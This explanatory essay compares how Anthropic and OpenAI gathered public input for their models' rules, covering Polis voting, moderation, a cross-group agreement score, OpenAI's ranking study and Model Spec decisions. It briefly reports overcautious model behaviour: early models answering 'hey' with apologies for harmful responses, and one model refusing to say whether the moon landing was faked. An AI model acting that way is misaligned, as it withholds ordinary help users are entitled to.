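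Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by the staff's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

### What the moderators removed

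The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements by itself, using criteria set in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly worded or technically impossible, and those about the product's abilities rather than its values. The moderators reworded statements instead of deleting them when they could. About a quarter of the statements, 275, remained.

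Removing duplicates and gibberish takes little away from the public's input, but some of the statements the moderators removed involved value judgments. They cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. But the statement is also an opinion about whether an AI should inform on its users, which has become a practical question now that AI agents can act on websites and send messages. The moderators also deleted a statement that would have barred people with criminal records from using AI, presumably because they considered it a matter of access to the product, which the exercise did not cover.

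### Agreement across groups

The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. Polis sorted participants into groups according to how they had voted, and it found two. The researchers then gave each statement a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the staff's constitution. That put the cutoff at 0.723, and at least half of the statements fell below it. The next table uses invented votes and assumes the groups are the same size.

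| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall agreement | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |
| 100% | 70% | 85% | 0.70 | Dropped |
| 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 0.29 | Dropped |

Under this rule, a large group can't impose a principle that the other group mostly rejects. Small minorities get much less protection, because Polis forms its groups from voting patterns across all statements. If a statement would harm 5% of the people in each group, and they object while everyone else agrees, it scores 0.90 and passes easily.

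Contested views drop out on both sides. One statement would have had AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another would have had it put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither passed, but vaguer versions of both ideas did. The final list, in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), includes one principle that favours "the common good between humans" and another that favours respect for "human autonomy". The list doesn't rank them, so when they conflict, the chatbot may still favour one side, depending on the models and the training process.

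Huang and colleagues take the generally lopsided votes as a sign of common ground. The typical split was about as uneven as 85% agreeing and 10% disagreeing. Some of that agreement must come from vague wording, since few people would oppose a principle like "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." The researchers accept that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

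Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles. For example, three statements against racism and sexism became one. Merging kept an idea from gaining weight because several people had submitted it independently. Anthropic was unsure that this was right, because keeping the repeats might have preserved majority opinion better. Its employees had repeated ideas in their own 58 principles, six of which contain the word "harmless".

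### What each list left out

About half of the concepts appear in both constitutions. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and they more often describe what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

The staff's list has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries, while the public's list has none, perhaps because only Americans took part. The staff also wrote roughly a dozen principles to discourage an AI from seeking power, preserving itself or claiming an identity, compared with only a few on the public's list. Only the public's list includes principles about adapting to people with disabilities and asking for clarification when a question is unclear. Each group missed principles that the other could have supplied, much as men and women made different errors in the Columbia experiment.

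### How the two models differed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Measure | Public's rules | Staff's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, judged by raters | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, judged by raters | 0 points | 22 points |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which turn wins in head-to-head comparisons into points. A lead of 22 points is small and means winning about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues report that this lead was only just statistically significant, whereas Anthropic reports no significant difference in its blog post. The paper's table labels the score "harmfulness", but its text labels it "harmlessness".

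The model with the public's rules showed less social bias on all nine traits in BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The improvement was especially large for disability. Anthropic described the overall difference as clear but small.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing two lists of rules, not two kinds of author. The public's list has several rules requiring impartiality, which employees could also have written. Anthropic also trained only one model on each list, so it is hard to know how much the results would vary if it repeated the training.

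On the opinion-poll test that Santurkar and colleagues developed, both models matched liberals slightly better than conservatives. The model with the public's rules matched every ideological group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the model with the staff's rules. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with its principles on impartiality. Rules from a representative sample produced a less representative model, at least on this test. People may prefer an impartial chatbot to one that answers polls as they would, so this isn't necessarily a failure. The model with the public's rules was also more forthcoming about facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

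Anthropic's engineers also made choices that no participant voted on. They used the same prompts for both models, which Anthropic later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" by apologizing for their harmful previous responses. The engineers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. Neither constitution specifies this weight, though getting it right mattered far more than the engineers had expected.

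### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI asked people about examples instead of principles. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compares the preferences of about 1,000 people with the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States and an average of roughly 37 people in each of the other countries. All of them had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language.

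Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which OpenAI thought the ideal answer might be subjective. For each prompt, they ranked four candidate responses and explained their ranking. Three reflected different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants therefore had a more varied choice than the near-identical responses Meta's researchers got when they sampled a model repeatedly would have given them.

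The participants did not review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, rank the same responses according to the document, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

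An agreement rate of 80% measures how often the model's rankings matched people's, not the share of rules that people approved of. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had learned from data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with people quite often without reading the Model Spec. Having the model rank the responses again without the document would show how much the rules contributed.

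OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the participants' rankings and explanations. In the other, a model generated new wording and tested whether it increased agreement. From one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and did not check the final wording with the participants.

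OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, gives the outcome of three proposals:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed on any topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
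| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended to allow it, but wanted more research and safeguards first |

The adopted change was modest because the earlier wording already allowed general political persuasion. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the new sentence but still bars tailored persuasion and restricts erotica to particular contexts.

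### Why OpenAI overruled its participants

An example in the Model Spec helps explain the decision on tailored persuasion. A 41-year-old father of two daughters plans to vote for a candidate and asks the chatbot to change his mind. The chatbot may give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but not a case tailored to him. If it did, anyone could pretend to be a 41-year-old father and get a message designed to manipulate one.

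Someone ranking answers to this one request could easily prefer the tailored answer without thinking of that risk. OpenAI makes a similar point about the whole study, in which people judged examples separately and did not weigh wider consequences such as mass political persuasion or, for erotica, children's safety. This is a good reason not to treat the rankings as final. But OpenAI chose the format and could have explained the risks to participants and asked again. Some might still have preferred the looser rule, and their answers would have been much harder to dismiss.

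### Consultation and drafting since 2025

OpenAI returned to some of the same people for a follow-up study. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that participants in the 2025 project had rated or written for each prompt. They first used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory (such as "be neutral and take a position on one side"). About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained.

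They released the criteria in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting opinions, while the core version keeps at most four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes both a request to avoid religious commentary and a request to explain the Islamic context, while the core version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

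To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the full version of the criteria matched the order of 75% of the pairs and the core version 76%, so dropping the conflicting opinions didn't reduce the match by this measure. However, a comparison with the combined ranking doesn't measure what a minority loses, because that ranking already favours the majority.

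The study produced a dataset but no new rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), any employee can comment on the rules or propose a change. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. The public can contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and projects like the 2025 consultation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit that consultation with several improvements in September 2025. The notes on the August 2026 update, which covers teenagers' relationships with chatbots and false premises in users' questions, don't mention a consultation.

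### How much say the public should have

The small number of participants matters less than who could take part. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate a whole country's opinion to within about three percentage points. But Anthropic's screening excluded people who took little interest in AI, and OpenAI's project excluded people who couldn't read English.

Participants also could not bind either company, so they provided evidence of public opinion without the authority that Coyne describes. The companies chose the questions too, with OpenAI selecting the prompts and Anthropic asking only how a chatbot should behave. Huang and colleagues warn that their method does not give the public a say in how an AI company is run, and that it could distract from that question.

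OpenAI gives public input the least weight on the rules that users can't change. Its Model Spec separates these hard rules from defaults, such as tone, which users can ask the chatbot to change. People who dislike a hard rule can only try to persuade the company, and OpenAI has said that it is less likely to adopt public proposals about rules that rank higher in its order of authority.

The usual defence is that safety limits require expertise, which is convincing for some rules. Few members of the public could judge which laboratory instructions would help someone spread a dangerous virus. Experts can estimate how much harm a rule would prevent, but their expertise doesn't settle how much freedom people should give up in return. A company could present the experts' evidence on erotica and political persuasion to a representative group, let the members discuss it, and publish its reasons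 whenever it rejects their advice. Researchers at both companies recommend more deliberation in future consultations.

Another defence is that anyone can read published rules. OpenAI argues that they help people tell whether a chatbot's behaviour is intended or a mistake. This is an advantage over ratings, since nobody could work out a company's policy by reading 160,000 comparisons, and the public learned of xAI's instructions to its raters only through a journalist. Outsiders can also test whether a model obeys its published rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed its constitution 84% of the time on average and that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the Model Spec 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. These scores came from AI judges made by the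 same company as the model under test, so the judges may have missed errors they shared with it.
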